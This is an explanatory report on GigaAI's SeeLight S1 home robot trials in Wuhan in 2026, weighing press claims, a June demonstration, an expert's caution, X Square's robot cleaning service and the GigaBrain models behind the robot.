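# What the Wuhan home robot trials still lack: the expert assessment of June 2026 and the evidence behind it

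## What is being tested in Wuhan, and in whose homes?

SeeLight S1 is a household robot from the Chinese company GigaAI (极佳视界). It has wheels and two arms with grippers, and it takes spoken orders for chores such as heating food, clearing the table and folding clothes. GigaAI unveiled it on 20 May 2026 in Wuhan, the capital of Hubei province in central China. Its Chinese name is 拾光 S1 (Shiguang S1, roughly "gathering up time"), and users call it Xiaoguang.

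The state newspaper Global Times picked up the story on 7 June in *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026), which described the S1 as the country's first general-purpose humanoid to be tested in real households. The headline also included an expert's caution that such robots still have to understand varied needs better and work more efficiently. How much can be concluded from the trials, or from the caution, depends on what GigaAI is testing, where, and who has observed it.

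Very few outsiders have seen the S1 in use. Most of what is public about it comes from GigaAI and reached readers through Chinese state media. The best first-hand account is *全国首个家庭通用机器人在武汉开启体验* (武, 2026). 武, a reporter for the state agency China News Service, visited an apartment in Wuhan on 5 June, gave a robot an order and timed the result.

### The robot and its maker

The S1 is 1.67 metres tall, has a rounded body and takes up less than a square metre of floor. 武 found that it moved smoothly and almost without noise. Two hours of charging are supposed to give eight hours of work, but a single visit was too short to check this. When the robot first enters a home, it scans the rooms and builds a three-dimensional map that includes the furniture. If the layout changes, the owner tells the robot to relearn its surroundings, and it updates the map within minutes, without a visit from an engineer.

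Ye Yun, vice-president for research and development at GigaAI's Wuhan firm, Hubei Giga World Robot Co., told China Daily that the robot detects rearranged furniture in real time and adjusts its work accordingly (*Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial*, 2026). By 武's account, however, someone has to notice the change and order the update, a difference that matters in a household that moves its chairs every day.

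GigaAI and the press call the S1 a humanoid although it has no legs. The industry uses the word loosely for machines with a roughly human upper body and reach, with or without legs. UBTECH, another Chinese manufacturer, sells a "full-sized wheeled humanoid robot", for example. Wheels make balance easier, but the robot still has to coordinate its arms, make sense of a room and behave safely close to people, according to *GigaAI SeeLight S1 begins home pilot deployment in Wuhan, China*, the trade site humanoid.guide's summary of an article in the American magazine Fast Company.

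GigaAI moved into home robots only recently. According to 智东西's *3个月狂揽35亿，全球顶配资本集体重仓极佳视界* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, the company was founded in 2023 and began with world models, neural networks that predict how a scene will change, for instance when a car turns or a hand pushes a cup. The humanoid.guide summary gives 2025 as the founding year, but the Chinese trade press is probably more reliable on this point. Investors put about 3.5 billion yuan into GigaAI in three rounds between March and June 2026, and Huawei's investment arm is among its backers.

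The province also has a stake. Hubei has set up a 10-billion-yuan fund for humanoid robots and wants local firms to supply 85% of the core components. GigaAI developed the S1 with two local bodies, the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Center and an industry alliance. China Daily quoted Huang Quanzhou for a view of the trials from outside the company, but he runs operations at the Innovation Center, which helped develop the robot.

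### How such a robot gets its skills

Zhu Zheng, GigaAI's co-founder and chief scientist, told Shen and Du that the S1 does not follow pre-written scripts. It runs on an embodied foundation model, a large neural network that engineers train on many tasks to control a robot's body. Until recently, developers usually built one model for each machine and one skill for each setting. Embodied foundation models combine vision, language and some grasp of how objects behave, and they handle every step from decision to motor movement, as 戴 and 张 (2026) explain in *世界机器人大会现场，TA们“上得厅堂下得厨房”*, a Xinhua report from the World Robot Conference in Beijing. An exhibitor's staff member told them that the approach changed because floor plans, furniture and lighting differ from home to home, and nobody can write all the rules in advance.

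A common form of embodied foundation model is the vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. Given an image of a kitchen counter and the instruction "heat the chicken wings", the model outputs commands for the arm joints and gripper for the next moment. It then takes in new images and repeats the process until the robot finishes the chore or fails.

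One source of examples for the network is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot from a distance. 人民日报海外版's *探访湖北人形机器人创新中心* (2026), a report in the overseas edition of People's Daily, describes the Innovation Center in Wuhan, where more than a hundred robots train on a floor of 3,100 square metres with dozens of full-size mock-ups of shops, restaurants and homes. In the mock supermarket, a trainer stands behind a robot and uses a hand controller to make it pick up an item and put it in a basket. Cameras on the robot's wrists film this while the system logs the path of each joint. Nearby, two trainers in virtual-reality headsets act out sweeping and tidying shelves, and motion-capture equipment turns their movements into data for the robot to imitate. The center produces 24,000 usable records a day, and annotators throw out the bad ones before training.

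Teleoperation also lets a person take over when a robot gets stuck, or do the whole chore through it, which makes demonstrations harder to judge. A viewer therefore needs to know the number of interventions, meaning the times a person has to help, correct or restart the machine. 武 writes that the S1 does its chores independently, but none of the June reports gives a count of interventions.

Generalisation is the ability to do a task correctly in a home, or with objects, that were not in the training data. Buyers would be paying for this ability, and it is the one robots most lack. In 光明网's *机器人离生活还有多远* (2026), a report by the state news site Guangming Online, Yang Haibo, co-founder of a company that makes training data and simulations for robots, said that robots fail when a table has a glass of water on it one day, fruit the next and scattered toys the day after. At the same conference in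 August, Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, said that robots could not yet carry out instructions on their own in any unfamiliar place.

### The demonstration in June

武 visited a 150-square-metre apartment in Optics Valley (光谷), Wuhan's technology district. The reporter asked a robot to fetch bread and then heat chicken wings in the microwave. The food was on the table in under eight minutes.

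Shen and Du call the place a model apartment and describe two S1 robots working in it at the same time. One fetched food, heated the chicken, cleared the table and loaded the dishwasher. The other took clothes out of a dryer, folded them and put them in a wardrobe. The robots had learned these chores in less than a month of training on site.

The Global Times took its account of the scene from the website of China News Service, and its photograph and technical explanations from Zhu. It gives the order as "Xiaoguang, please prepare breakfast," which differs from the agency's report. There, the order that 武 gave named the bread, the wings and the appliance, so the robot only had to work out how to do the job. "Prepare breakfast" also leaves the robot to choose the menu. This difference bears directly on the expert's complaint about understanding. A robot that responds to "prepare breakfast"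 with bread and chicken may have chosen sensibly, or it may have practised one fixed breakfast under that name. There may have been two orders on two occasions, but the specific one is better attested because the person who gave it wrote the report.

The visit is fair evidence that the S1 can complete a long task in a kitchen it knows. Heating and serving food takes many steps, each of which depends on the ones before it, so a robot that drops the plate at step nine has failed the whole task. But the visit is hardly evidence of generalisation, because the robot had practised in the same rooms. A family would want to know whether the robot would also need a month of training in their home. Ye told China Daily that the S1 adapts to the layouts of different homes, but GigaAI has not backed this with a published test in homes new to the robot.

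The eight minutes are also hard to interpret because they include the microwave's running time, which neither report separates from the time the robot spent moving.

In June, the company counted seven subtasks that the robot could do. 武 names four of them: heating food, washing dishes, folding clothes and cleaning the table. Heating food alone involves more than ten steps, such as gripping, opening and closing doors and keeping time, and the team trained each step over a thousand times. (*中国初の家庭向け汎用ロボット、湖北省武漢市で体験運用開始* (2026), from the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online (人民網日本語版), puts the figure at several thousand.) That comes to at least ten thousand practice runs for one chore. Some of this training should carry over to other tasks, since opening a microwave is similar to opening a cupboard, but the reports don't cover how much.

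GigaAI's promotional video shows the S1 doing far more. By China Daily's description, it makes the bed, warms bread, stir-fries tomatoes and eggs, pours milk, loads the washing machine, cleans the toilet and wipes its hands afterwards, hangs out the laundry, straightens the sofa, feeds the fish and waters the plants. That is well over seven chores, however they are counted. But project manager Shang Dengke told 武 that the team was still teaching the robot to feed goldfish, arrange flowers and tidy toys. Reading picture books, keeping people company and cleaning up after pets were further off. At least one chore in the video, feeding the fish, was therefore still in training in early June. A video needs only one successful take, which doesn't show that the robot can do the chore reliably every day.

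### Whose homes?

The press coverage conflates the model apartment, a first batch of 100 robots that GigaAI placed in housing, and a later offer of 100 free places to ordinary families. The repeated figure of 100 adds to the confusion. eWeek's *China’s GigaAI Sends 100 Humanoid Robots Into Homes for Real-World Chore Trial* (2026) places the robots in homes in its headline but in "model homes" a few paragraphs later. The Global Times headline refers to real-home trials, but in the article Zhu promises that trials will open to real households in the third quarter of the year, which had not begun when the article appeared.

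Nobody disputes the nature of the model apartment. It is a showroom in which GigaAI controls the furniture, the groceries and the visitors.

It is less clear where the first 100 robots are. According to 武, they had moved into residential communities for large-scale testing. Shen and Du describe them as being in "household testing". According to the humanoid.guide summary from May, the first 100 units were to go into the homes of GigaAI's own employees at the end of that month. 智东西 reports orders for a hundred home robots but doesn't name a buyer. Company publicity from August mentions a housing community called 光谷之寓 (roughly "Optics Valley Residence").

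These descriptions could all be true if GigaAI's staff live in that community and the company or a partner paid for the robots. That is the most likely reading, though no source confirms it. In that case, the first batch would be a real test, since employees' kitchens are as cluttered as anyone's, but its users would be unusual. Employees know which phrases the robot responds to, can restart it, and have little reason to complain in public. GigaAI has not disclosed how many of the hundred robots are in occupied apartments, how many hours they work, or how often they fail.

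Only the free trial places would put the S1 in strangers' homes. GigaAI announced 100 of them in Wuhan, open to applications from families with older people, children or pets. Zhu told China Daily that the selection would reflect real households and cover different family structures. The company would provide guidance and a channel for complaints. With users' consent, it would also collect data from the robot's work to find faults and improve the product. As of 8 June, it had yet to release full details. Its WeChat account had already received more than 2,000 messages from people who wanted to sign up, including one from a couple, both 75, who live without help and struggle with cooking and cleaning. Even Huang, at the Innovation Center, described the free trial as the step from laboratories and factories into real households, which suggests that the robots already in housing had not quite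 made that step.

The sources disagree about when that step would come.

| Source | First 100 robots | Free places for families | Next product step |
|---|---|---|---|
| humanoid.guide, after Fast Company (May) | Employees' homes, end of May 2026 | First half of 2027 | S1 in shops in June 2027 |
| 武 (June) | Already in residential communities | Third quarter of 2026 | Upgraded hardware, no date |
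| Shen and Du (June) | Already in household testing | Third quarter of 2026 | SeeLight S2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| China Daily (June) | Not mentioned | Third quarter of 2026 | Not mentioned |

The slower timetable is the older one, so if both sets of reports are accurate, the family trials were brought forward by at least three months between May and early June. GigaAI may have decided to hurry after the launch drew attention, or one side may have misunderstood the plan. None of the reports mentions the other date.

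### The promised S2

The upgrade was due in the same quarter as the family trials. According to 武, the engineers intended to make the chassis 60% smaller in volume, increase battery life by 70%, expand the operating range by 40%, and give the robot a reach of up to 2.2 metres, high enough to fetch things from top shelves and wipe windows. Shen and Du give the upgraded robot's name as SeeLight S2 and report much the same changes, along with improved algorithms.

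Taken at face value, the battery figure would mean about thirteen and a half hours of work on one charge. A base with 40% of the old volume would be only about a quarter narrower if its proportions stayed the same. The smaller base is meant for narrow corridors, small apartments and compact kitchens and bathrooms, which suggests that the S1 is a tight fit in many of the homes it was built for, and that a 150-square-metre apartment is an easier setting than many of them. UBTECH advertises that its wheeled humanoid can turn in a passage 0.8 metres wide and work up to a height of 1.8 metres, but the June reports give no comparable passage width for the S1.

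Nearly all the announced changes are to the robot's body. A bigger battery and a longer reach might help a little with efficiency, one of the two shortcomings in the Global Times headline. The other is understanding what a household wants, and any improvement there would have to come from the "improved algorithms", about which GigaAI gave no detail.

### What had happened by December 2026

The third quarter ended on 30 September. News coverage in Chinese and English up to early December contains no sign that the free family trials had opened, that the S2 had appeared, or that GigaAI had published any results from the first 100 robots.

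On 21 August the company launched a different machine, a general-purpose humanoid on two legs, according to the Hong Kong Commercial Daily's *極佳視界發布通用雙足人形機器人Maker L01 曾獲華為哈勃投資* (2026). The most recent news of the S1 came four days later, in 今日热点网's *媒体聚焦丨红星美凯龙携手拾光 SeeLight，让通用机器人离“家”更近一步* (2026). It is company publicity, written partly in the first person plural, about a partnership with the furniture-mall chain Red Star Macalline. It says the S1 is working in real home settings in the 光谷之寓 community and calls SeeLight the first consumer brand to operate robots in homes at scale, but gives no number of households, list of chores or success rate. The partners plan to use the robots in shopping malls to guide customers, patrol the floor and greet shoppers, a much easier job than clearing a stranger's kitchen table. They might also open showrooms in the malls.

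A delay is a simpler explanation than placements made without publicity, and the timetable reported in May, with free placements in the first half of 2027, would allow for one. Unpublicised placements are possible, but they would be odd for a company that announced the places to the national press and had more than 2,000 messages from would-be participants within three weeks of the launch. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) reports that the American company Sunday released figures on 4 December for its robot Memo folding laundry in 20 homes new to it, so publishing results from homes is evidently possible at this stage of the technology. For the S1, the fullest public record of a chore from start to finish is still the bread and chicken wings of 5 June.

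## What did the expert say, and which robots do the reported faults describe?

Global Times attributed both criticisms in its headline, about understanding and efficiency, to one expert. The only academic in the article is Li Yonglu, an associate professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who studies robot learning. Li's remarks come close to the criticism about understanding but do not address efficiency. For efficiency, Global Times relied on media reports that it did not name. At least one of these was probably about a different robot, made by the Shenzhen company X Square Robot.

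### The article and its sources

Zhu, GigaAI's chief scientist, is the only person in the article who spoke to Global Times. Shen and Du took Li's remarks from Vista (Vista看天下), a Chinese magazine. In their summary, Li says that playing Go or solving mathematical problems can be easier for robots than grasping objects or folding clothes, an instance of Moravec's paradox. Li adds that home robots have made people reassess the value of domestic labour, because many chores that look simple are among the hardest for robots. Li also says that robots still struggle with judgment, understanding and reasoning, as well as with movement and handling.

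Li's remarks are all about robots in general. They come directly after Zhu's explanation of why GigaAI tests unfinished robots in real homes, and the reporters link the two with the words "the challenge", so a reader could easily think Li was assessing the S1. Nothing in the article indicates that Li had seen the S1 or commented on GigaAI.

Shen and Du don't give the title or date of the Vista article, so it is hard to tell what Li was responding to. Vista was covering the subject at the time. *149元请机器人上门保洁，自变量的野心藏不住了* (2026), a commentary on X Square by the finance blog 金角财经, cites a Vista piece about people paid to wash dishes at home to provide training data for AI. Li's point about domestic labour would fit that piece, but it would also fit one about robot cleaners.

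The headline's wording does not closely match even the first criticism. Li speaks of "understanding", but in the article only Zhu mentions a household's differing needs, and expects the upgraded S2 to meet more of them. Li's remark, as reported, could mean that a robot fails to understand a scene (the cup is full, so it must stay upright) or a person (the cup is still in use, so it should stay on the table).

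The efficiency half has no basis in Li's reported remarks. It matches the paragraph after them, where Shen and Du repeat the unnamed media's complaints about slow robots. Ten days earlier, Zhou Di, a senior engineer at the Ministry of Science and Technology, had said something closer to the headline. *China’s X Square Launches Home Cleaning Robot Service in Beijing, Shenzhen* (Hu, 2026), a report for the financial news outlet Yicai, says Zhou saw much room for improvement in the hardware and algorithms of home service robots. Global Times does not mention Zhou, and "room for improvement" is a stock phrase, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

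Calling the S1 China's "first general-purpose humanoid" in real households is also problematic. X Square's robot, which also has wheels and two arms, had been working in customers' homes since March, and Shenzhen Daily had already called it a first in *China’s first domestic cleaning robot enters service in Shenzhen* (2026). The claim for the S1 therefore depends on the term "general-purpose", which has no agreed test. According to the evidence available in June, the S1 had seven trained subtasks, about as many as X Square listed for its own robot.

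### Li's research and business interests

Li is well placed to judge home robots in general. Li's homepage lists a 2021 doctorate in computer science from Shanghai Jiao Tong and many papers. The earlier papers are mostly about teaching computers to recognise what people in pictures are doing, and the later ones are often about robots. One of these, on software that assists a person demonstrating a task to a robot, won the 2025 prize for human-robot interaction at ICRA, a major robotics conference. Others deal with diagnosing and correcting a robot's mistakes in handling objects, and with tracking the shape of a garment as it bends. Li's group also helped to create GM-100, a set of 100 detailed tasks for testing robots. In 2018 Li's team presented at a contest called the Tidy Up My Room Challenge.

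One of the 2025 papers is about making vision-language-action models run faster, so Li has surely thought about efficiency. In November 2026, Li told the technology outlet 36Kr that large models decide too slowly to control a robot that is pouring water (邱, 2026, *硬氪首发丨上交系物理AI公司获蚂蚁、元璟领投数亿元，数据综合成本低于行业30%*). The headline appeared more than five months before that interview, so the interview cannot be its source.

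The same interview shows that Li has a commercial interest in how capable people think robots are. Li founded RhOS, which supplies robot makers and model developers with training data, evaluation and help with training. It has raised several hundred million yuan in two rounds, the second led by the fintech company Ant Group. Its founder benefits if customers believe that robots still have a lot to learn, and also if investors believe that robots can learn it soon. 邱 does not give a founding date, so RhOS may not have existed when Li spoke to Vista. Global Times mentions only Li's university post. This interest does not make Li's remarks wrong, and most roboticists would agree with them.

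### Moravec's paradox

The paradox is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who described it in the book *Mind Children* (1988). Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive things and move around. He attributed the difference to evolution. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to become good at seeing, balancing and grasping, which the brain does without conscious effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it difficult because they are not especially good at it. The effort a task takes a person is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to automate.

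Li's version replaces draughts with Go and the one-year-old's skills with grasping and folding. *149元保洁，机器人先被普通家庭上了一课* (梁, 2026), an article by a Jiemian News reporter, gives the example of wiping a table. A language model can produce a sensible cleaning plan at once, but a robot has to find the table, work out which things on it can be moved, and decide how to extend its arm, along what path and with how much force. It can fail at any of these steps even if the plan is sensible.

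This explains why a robot that can follow a spoken sentence may still fumble with a sock. It works less well as a general rule that thinking is easy for machines and moving is hard, because robots now dance and do flips on stage, which takes the kind of motor skill Moravec thought difficult. Zhu told Shen and Du that such skills rely on the robot's "cerebellum" and that developers can train many of them in simulation, by trial and error, with fairly mature methods. Housework relies on the "brain", by which Zhu means understanding the surroundings, planning, acting and continuing to learn in a place that keeps changing. The distinction is sound, although Zhu has a product to sell. A dancing robot mostly has to control its own body on a flat floor, while a robot folding a shirt also has to handle cloth that takes a different shape every time.

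The paradox does not fully explain Li's remarks either. It implies that robots reason well and handle objects badly, but Li says that they also struggle with judgment, understanding and reasoning. Li most likely means reasoning about physical situations, which is the subject of much of Li's research. 梁 gives the example of a model that may copy the movements of wiping a table without understanding why it should first push back a plate near the edge, which skill at Go would not help it understand. Li calls the missing ability "physical intuition", a roughly correct judgment about objects that needs no elaborate reasoning. Li told 邱 that a gorilla, for example, will try to break open a fruit without knowing what kind it is.

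The paradox is also no guide to how fast the gap can close. It describes which tasks are harder at a given time, and that changes. Go was a standard example of something computers did badly until DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and Li now lists it among the easier things. Sunday's laundry results from December suggest that folding clothes, Li's example of a hard task, may also be becoming easier for robots. Moravec did not consider the gap permanent, and expected robots with human intelligence to be common within about fifty years.

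Another explanation, now popular among roboticists, is that robots lack training data. Language models learned from text that was already on the internet, but nothing similar exists for physical work. "We don't have a robot internet yet," Christoforos Mavrogiannis of the University of Michigan told AFP (*AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China's living rooms*, 2026). Li made the same point to 邱, comparing the work to making a cake when you have to start by sowing the seeds. If this is the main obstacle, the gap should close about as fast as companies can collect the right recordings.

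The amount of data still to be collected is uncertain. According to 金角财经, people in the industry generally believe that a general-purpose humanoid needs tens of millions of hours of good handling data, or even more than a hundred million, and in June the whole industry had a few hundred thousand. In November, Li thought the industry might have recorded several million hours of robots and people picking things up and putting them down, though 50,000 or fewer might be enough for that kind of task. Growth over five months may explain part of the difference, but the two estimates probably also cover different things, since Li considers only 20–30% of the industry's data usable. Li thinks the industry lacks recordings of rarer movements with complicated contact, which often need special force and touch sensors.

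Li forecasts that building up data, models and hardware will take about another year and a half. At best, the industry would reach a steadier stage in late 2027 or early 2028, when models can get a passing mark in hundreds or thousands of settings and robots at work can supply data for further training. Li did not give a date for a robot that can run a household. Li's evidence that machines can learn physical common sense cheaply comes from computer games. Li's group trained a model on 1,000 games and tested it on 200 it had never seen, where it did better than several rival methods. This is evidence that a model can apply what it learns about cause and effect to new situations, but it does not test whether a robot can pick up a wet plate.

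### Where the timings came from

In Shen and Du's passage on efficiency, users of robot housekeeping services complain that tidying four books can take more than five minutes, that folding one piece of clothing often takes over ten, and that the robot sometimes spills water when it tries to grasp a mug. They add that the robot moves so sluggishly that it seems to be dawdling on purpose.

These complaints are probably not about the S1, because GigaAI was not offering a housekeeping service and its family trials had not opened. The first 100 robots may have had users, but no known report includes a quote from any of them.

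X Square did have customers. Hu writes that Yicai ordered a cleaning visit and watched the company's robot take about six minutes to arrange four books neatly. This is probably the source of the first complaint, because both accounts give the same unusual number of books and a similar time, and Hu's was published only ten days before the Global Times article. However, the complaint's "more than five minutes" is a slightly odd way to report "about six", and another journalist may have timed another visit.

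The other two complaints are harder to match to a particular robot. AFP watched an X Square robot take "several minutes" to fold a pair of trousers, which would not normally mean more than ten. The word "often" in the Global Times version also suggests more than one observation. No known account of an X Square visit mentions a mug or spilled water.

| Complaint in Shen and Du | Closest known observation | Match |
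|---|---|---|
| Four books, more than five minutes | Hu: X Square robot, about six minutes | Close |
| One garment, often more than ten minutes | AFP: X Square robot, trousers, several minutes | Weak |
| Spilled water when grasping a mug | None | None |

The garment and the mug could come from other visits by the same robot, or from another company's robot. X Square's robot was not the only slow one. *WAIC观察｜机器人进家* (胡, 2026), by the Yicai reporter who covered X Square's service, describes several slow-moving home robots at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July. Some did not respond promptly to spoken orders in the noisy hall. Staff from two exhibitors, Fourier and Spirit AI (千寻智能), said that the housework on their stands was only a demonstration and that they had no plans yet to put the robots in homes.

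The timings are only a rough guide to the S1. X Square's robot took six minutes for four books, or 90 seconds a book, which sounds much worse than the S1's time of under eight minutes for bread and hot chicken wings. But the S1 had practised in that kitchen, whereas an X Square engineer told AFP that the company sends its robots into a "completely unfamiliar environment". The S1 also waits for a spoken order, while X Square's robot uses its cameras to look for things to tidy. The engineer said future versions would respond to voice commands.

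### The cleaning service in Beijing and Shenzhen

X Square Robot (自变量) develops robots and the models that control them. It runs the cleaning service with 58 Daojia, the home-services platform of the Chinese company 58.com. The service began in Shenzhen in March 2026 and later expanded to Beijing. A customer books a three-hour visit, and a human cleaner, a robot and an engineer arrive together. The engineer provides technical support and keeps the visit safe. The robot stays off unless the customer agrees to use it.

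In May and June a visit cost 148 or 149 yuan, about 22 US dollars. Hu found that an ordinary cleaner on the platform cost about the same, and 梁 describes the fee as the price of a complete human cleaning visit in which the robot does part of the work. The customer therefore pays little or nothing extra for the robot and the engineer. In March a Shenzhen resident told Shenzhen Daily that a session cost 74 yuan, about half the price of a clean without a robot, so early customers were apparently getting a discount.

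According to the service manual, the robot works in open areas such as the living room, dining room and entrance. It surveys the room, tidies tabletops, folds clothes, puts away shoes, arranges the sofa and takes out the rubbish. Hu adds that it cannot sweep, mop or clean awkward corners, so the human cleaner still does most of the ordinary cleaning.

The first local coverage was much more positive. In Shenzhen Daily's account of a visit to a resident called Chen Guo, the robot returned books from the sofa to the bookcase, wiped surfaces, cleaned the cat's litter box and helped the cleaner to fold a duvet, each holding a corner. The newspaper also listed sweeping among the robot's jobs, which Hu contradicts. The interviewee supplied the photograph, and it is not clear whether a reporter was present. A month later, Shenzhen Daily's *Shenzhen's home-cleaning robot service grabs overseas attention*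 (2026) described a more modest role for the robot, which wiped tables, picked up debris, tied rubbish bags and helped with the sheets, while the cleaner did the complex work that required judgment. Li said that robots lack judgment, among other things, and the service seems to divide the work accordingly.

Journalists who watched the robot were less impressed than the Shenzhen newspaper. The one Yicai saw was 1.6 metres tall, with wheels and long arms. It was slow with the books and seemed unsure what to do when something unexpected happened. Hu reports that a poor network connection can also make its movements shaky. AFP followed a 56-year-old cleaner, Lin Meiqiong, to a flat in Beijing, where she scrubbed the floor on her knees while the robot picked up rubbish and folded clothes from a sofa. To fold the trousers, it raised its upper body until the fabric hung taut, laid them flat and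 folded them in half. Lin said the robot had reduced her workload "a bit". The customer, Tan Pei, found the robot imperfect but thought it had folded the trousers "quite well".

The worst visit on record comes from 金角财经's second-hand account of a technology blogger's experience. The robot got stuck near the front door for ten minutes, then spent a minute or two processing each simple action at the desk, about the same pace as Yicai reported for the four books. It recognised the shoes but could not locate the shoe cabinet, and left them underneath it. It then used the gripper that had just held the shoes to fold a pillow cover, which it dropped on the floor. Greater speed would not have prevented these mistakes, because finding the cabinet and recognising that shoes are dirty require understanding. The visit therefore supports the first criticism in the Global Times headline as well as the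 second.

An engineer was there to intervene, but none of these accounts includes a count of interventions. 梁 acknowledges that such a robot may need remote assistance, put slippers in the kitchen or stop halfway through wiping a table to "think".

The number of visits is also uncertain. X Square's safety supervisor told Hu in May that the service had received more than 400 orders since its launch the month before, and that the company had dozens of robots in Beijing. AFP reported in June that around 200 households had booked since March. Euronews' *China tests AI robot cleaners in homes* also gives about 200, but it features the same cleaner and probably relies on the same reporting. The June figure is lower even though it covers a longer period. A backlog could explain the difference if the 400 were orders placed and the 200 were homes visited. There was already a wait in March, when one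 Shenzhen resident could not find a slot before 1 April. Repeat orders could also explain some of the difference, though most customers seem to have booked out of curiosity. The supervisor said many were content creators who wanted to film the robot or families who wanted their children to see one.

X Square's staff mostly describe the visits as a way to learn. The supervisor told Hu that the company uses data from the visits to improve its algorithms, and that this data is more valuable than factory training data because every home is different. The company's chief operating officer, Yang Qian, has called the home the ultimate test for general-purpose robots, according to 金角财经. But the visits produce little data. Even if all 400 orders had led to full three-hour visits, the robots would have spent 1,200 hours in homes, which is by any estimate a tiny fraction of what the industry had already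 recorded. The visits can help only through their variety, which shows the company kinds of failure it would not have thought to stage.

梁 interprets the service as not meant to replace cleaners, but the company is not quoted saying so. This interpretation fits what X Square's founder, Wang Qian, told the reporter. Wang said the priority for now is to let users see a robot understand a task and do some work that only people could do before, and that proving the business can earn money comes later. In March the company had sounded more confident. It told Shenzhen Daily that it had solved the problem of unpredictable homes and cut costs enough to make large-scale commercial use viable, but two months later its robot needed six minutes to handle four books.

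## Why is it hard for a robot to understand what a household wants?

According to the Global Times headline, home robots still have to understand varied needs better. One difficulty is that people at home give short orders. A person told to "tidy the table" fills in the missing details from years of living in homes, but a robot has to get them from its cameras, its training or the people in the room.

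### From three words to a tidy table

After breakfast, a kitchen table might hold two plates, a half-full mug, a red spoon, a ring of keys, a packet of tablets and a child's drawing.

The robot first has to find these things in the camera image and match them to names. Overlapping objects, glass and shiny metal make this harder. GigaAI has tested the skill with orders that name one object among several, such as a spoon of a particular colour. *GigaBrain-0.7* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the company's newest published model, reports that GigaAI's Maker H01 humanoid succeeded with the spoon in 56% of trials after training on such tasks. A cheap pair of tabletop arms, the AgileX PiPER, succeeded every time with the same base model. A trial counted as a success only if the robot handled the right object, so the score reflects both recognition and grasping. Since the tabletop arms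 did so well, the H01's failures probably had at least as much to do with its body as with telling colours apart.

The robot can't tell from the image which of the objects it may move. The mug's owner may have finished with it or may only have gone to answer the door. The drawing could be scrap paper or a present for a grandmother. Someone may have left the tablets in plain view as a reminder to take them. A robot that clears everything will eventually throw away something the family wanted, which is much worse than clearing only obvious rubbish and leaving the table untidy. The family can still put a forgotten mug in the sink later, but they can't get the drawing back once the rubbish has gone.

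The robot also needs to know where each object belongs. Most people keep spoons in a kitchen drawer, so a model trained on many homes can make a fair guess at the room and the type of furniture, but it has little basis for choosing among five closed drawers. The S1's map of the rooms includes the furniture but doesn't show what the family keeps inside it. If the robot guesses, it may put the keys somewhere neat where nobody will look for them. The table will look the way the family wanted, so they may not notice the mistake until they need the keys.

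The order of the steps matters too. The robot has to empty the mug before putting it in the dishwasher, and clear the table before wiping it. If it picks up a plate with each arm, it has no gripper free for the dishwasher door. *MoMaStage* (2026), a paper on long indoor tasks for mobile robots, notes that a robot can also complete one step in a way that prevents it from starting the next. For example, it might set a plate down safely but so close to the wall that the gripper no longer fits around the rim.

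Even low error rates add up over a long task. If a chore has ten steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole chore succeeds only about 60% of the time, unless the robot detects and corrects its mistakes. Each step also involves the difficulties of grasping and handling that Li described.

To notice a mistake, the robot has to check the result, but "tidy" has no fixed end point to check against. An empty table looks tidy even if the spoon has fallen behind a chair. A model that sees only the current image may not be able to tell whether it is about to start a step or has just failed at it. Ye and colleagues (2026) show such a model repeating the same movements. Given a short memory of recent images, the model stopped looping and continued the task.

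### How GigaAI's models turn an order into movement

GigaAI used its GigaBrain models to launch the S1 and the Maker H01, which it sells as an industrial robot, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Embodied AI, Robotics Developer GigaAI Raises USD518 Million Over Three Months*. Zhu Zheng and Ye Yun co-wrote the GigaBrain papers, so the research and the claims in the press come from the same people.

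*GigaBrain-0* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the first model, which takes in colour images, depth measurements and a written instruction. A vision-language model, already trained on pictures and text, uses these to produce a short sentence with the next subgoal, a path of ten points across the image for the gripper to follow, and a coded version of the movement. A second network then generates the motor commands for the next moment.

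Engineers train the second network by flow matching. They mix a movement *a*, demonstrated by a person, with random noise *ε* to get *τa* + (1 − *τ*)*ε*, where *τ* is a number between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict *a* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the demonstrated movement. In use, it starts from pure noise and follows its predictions in small steps until it reaches a movement that suits the image and the instruction. The movement is new each time, but it resembles what the demonstrators did in similar situations.

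Zhu's claim that the robot does not follow pre-written scripts is therefore fair, since no engineer writes out the arm's path or the steps of a chore. But GigaBrain-0's planning was more restricted than the claim suggests. To label the training data, the team had a language model describe each subtask using a template and a fixed list of standard phrases for actions such as picking up an object, putting it in a container or opening an appliance. A model trained on these labels has no phrase for leaving a drink where it is because someone hasn't finished it.

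GigaAI recorded 1,182 hours of robot data for GigaBrain-0, in places ranging from private homes to bubble-tea shops, and added public datasets. It then used a world model to make about ten new versions of each video clip with different colours, materials and lighting, and further versions from other camera angles. This should help a robot trained with white cupboards cope with blue ones. But the action is the same in every version. If the cup goes into the left-hand cupboard in the original clip, it goes there in all the copies, so the model learns nothing from them about where another family keeps its cups.

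*GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) followed in February and added reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, using a world model to predict the outcomes. GigaBrain-0.7 came out in August. Of its more than 37,000 hours of training data, 55% comes from real robots, 22% from people using hand-held grippers and 8% from first-person video. The rest is simulated or generated. SeeLight S1 does not appear by name among the 16 types of robot in the data, and the team ran its physical tests on the H01 and on AgileX arms. The results are therefore evidence about GigaAI's technology and only indirectly about the robot in Wuhan.

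GigaBrain-0.7 has a planner, a predictor and a controller. The planner describes the scene and chooses the next subtask. The predictor builds on *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a world model that GigaAI designed to evaluate robots' behaviour. It generates a picture of how the scene should soon look and estimates how far the subtask has progressed. The controller turns the output of both into movement. The predictor raised success on some tasks, from 0% to 80% at gift wrapping and from 40% to 55% at sorting cubes with the H01.

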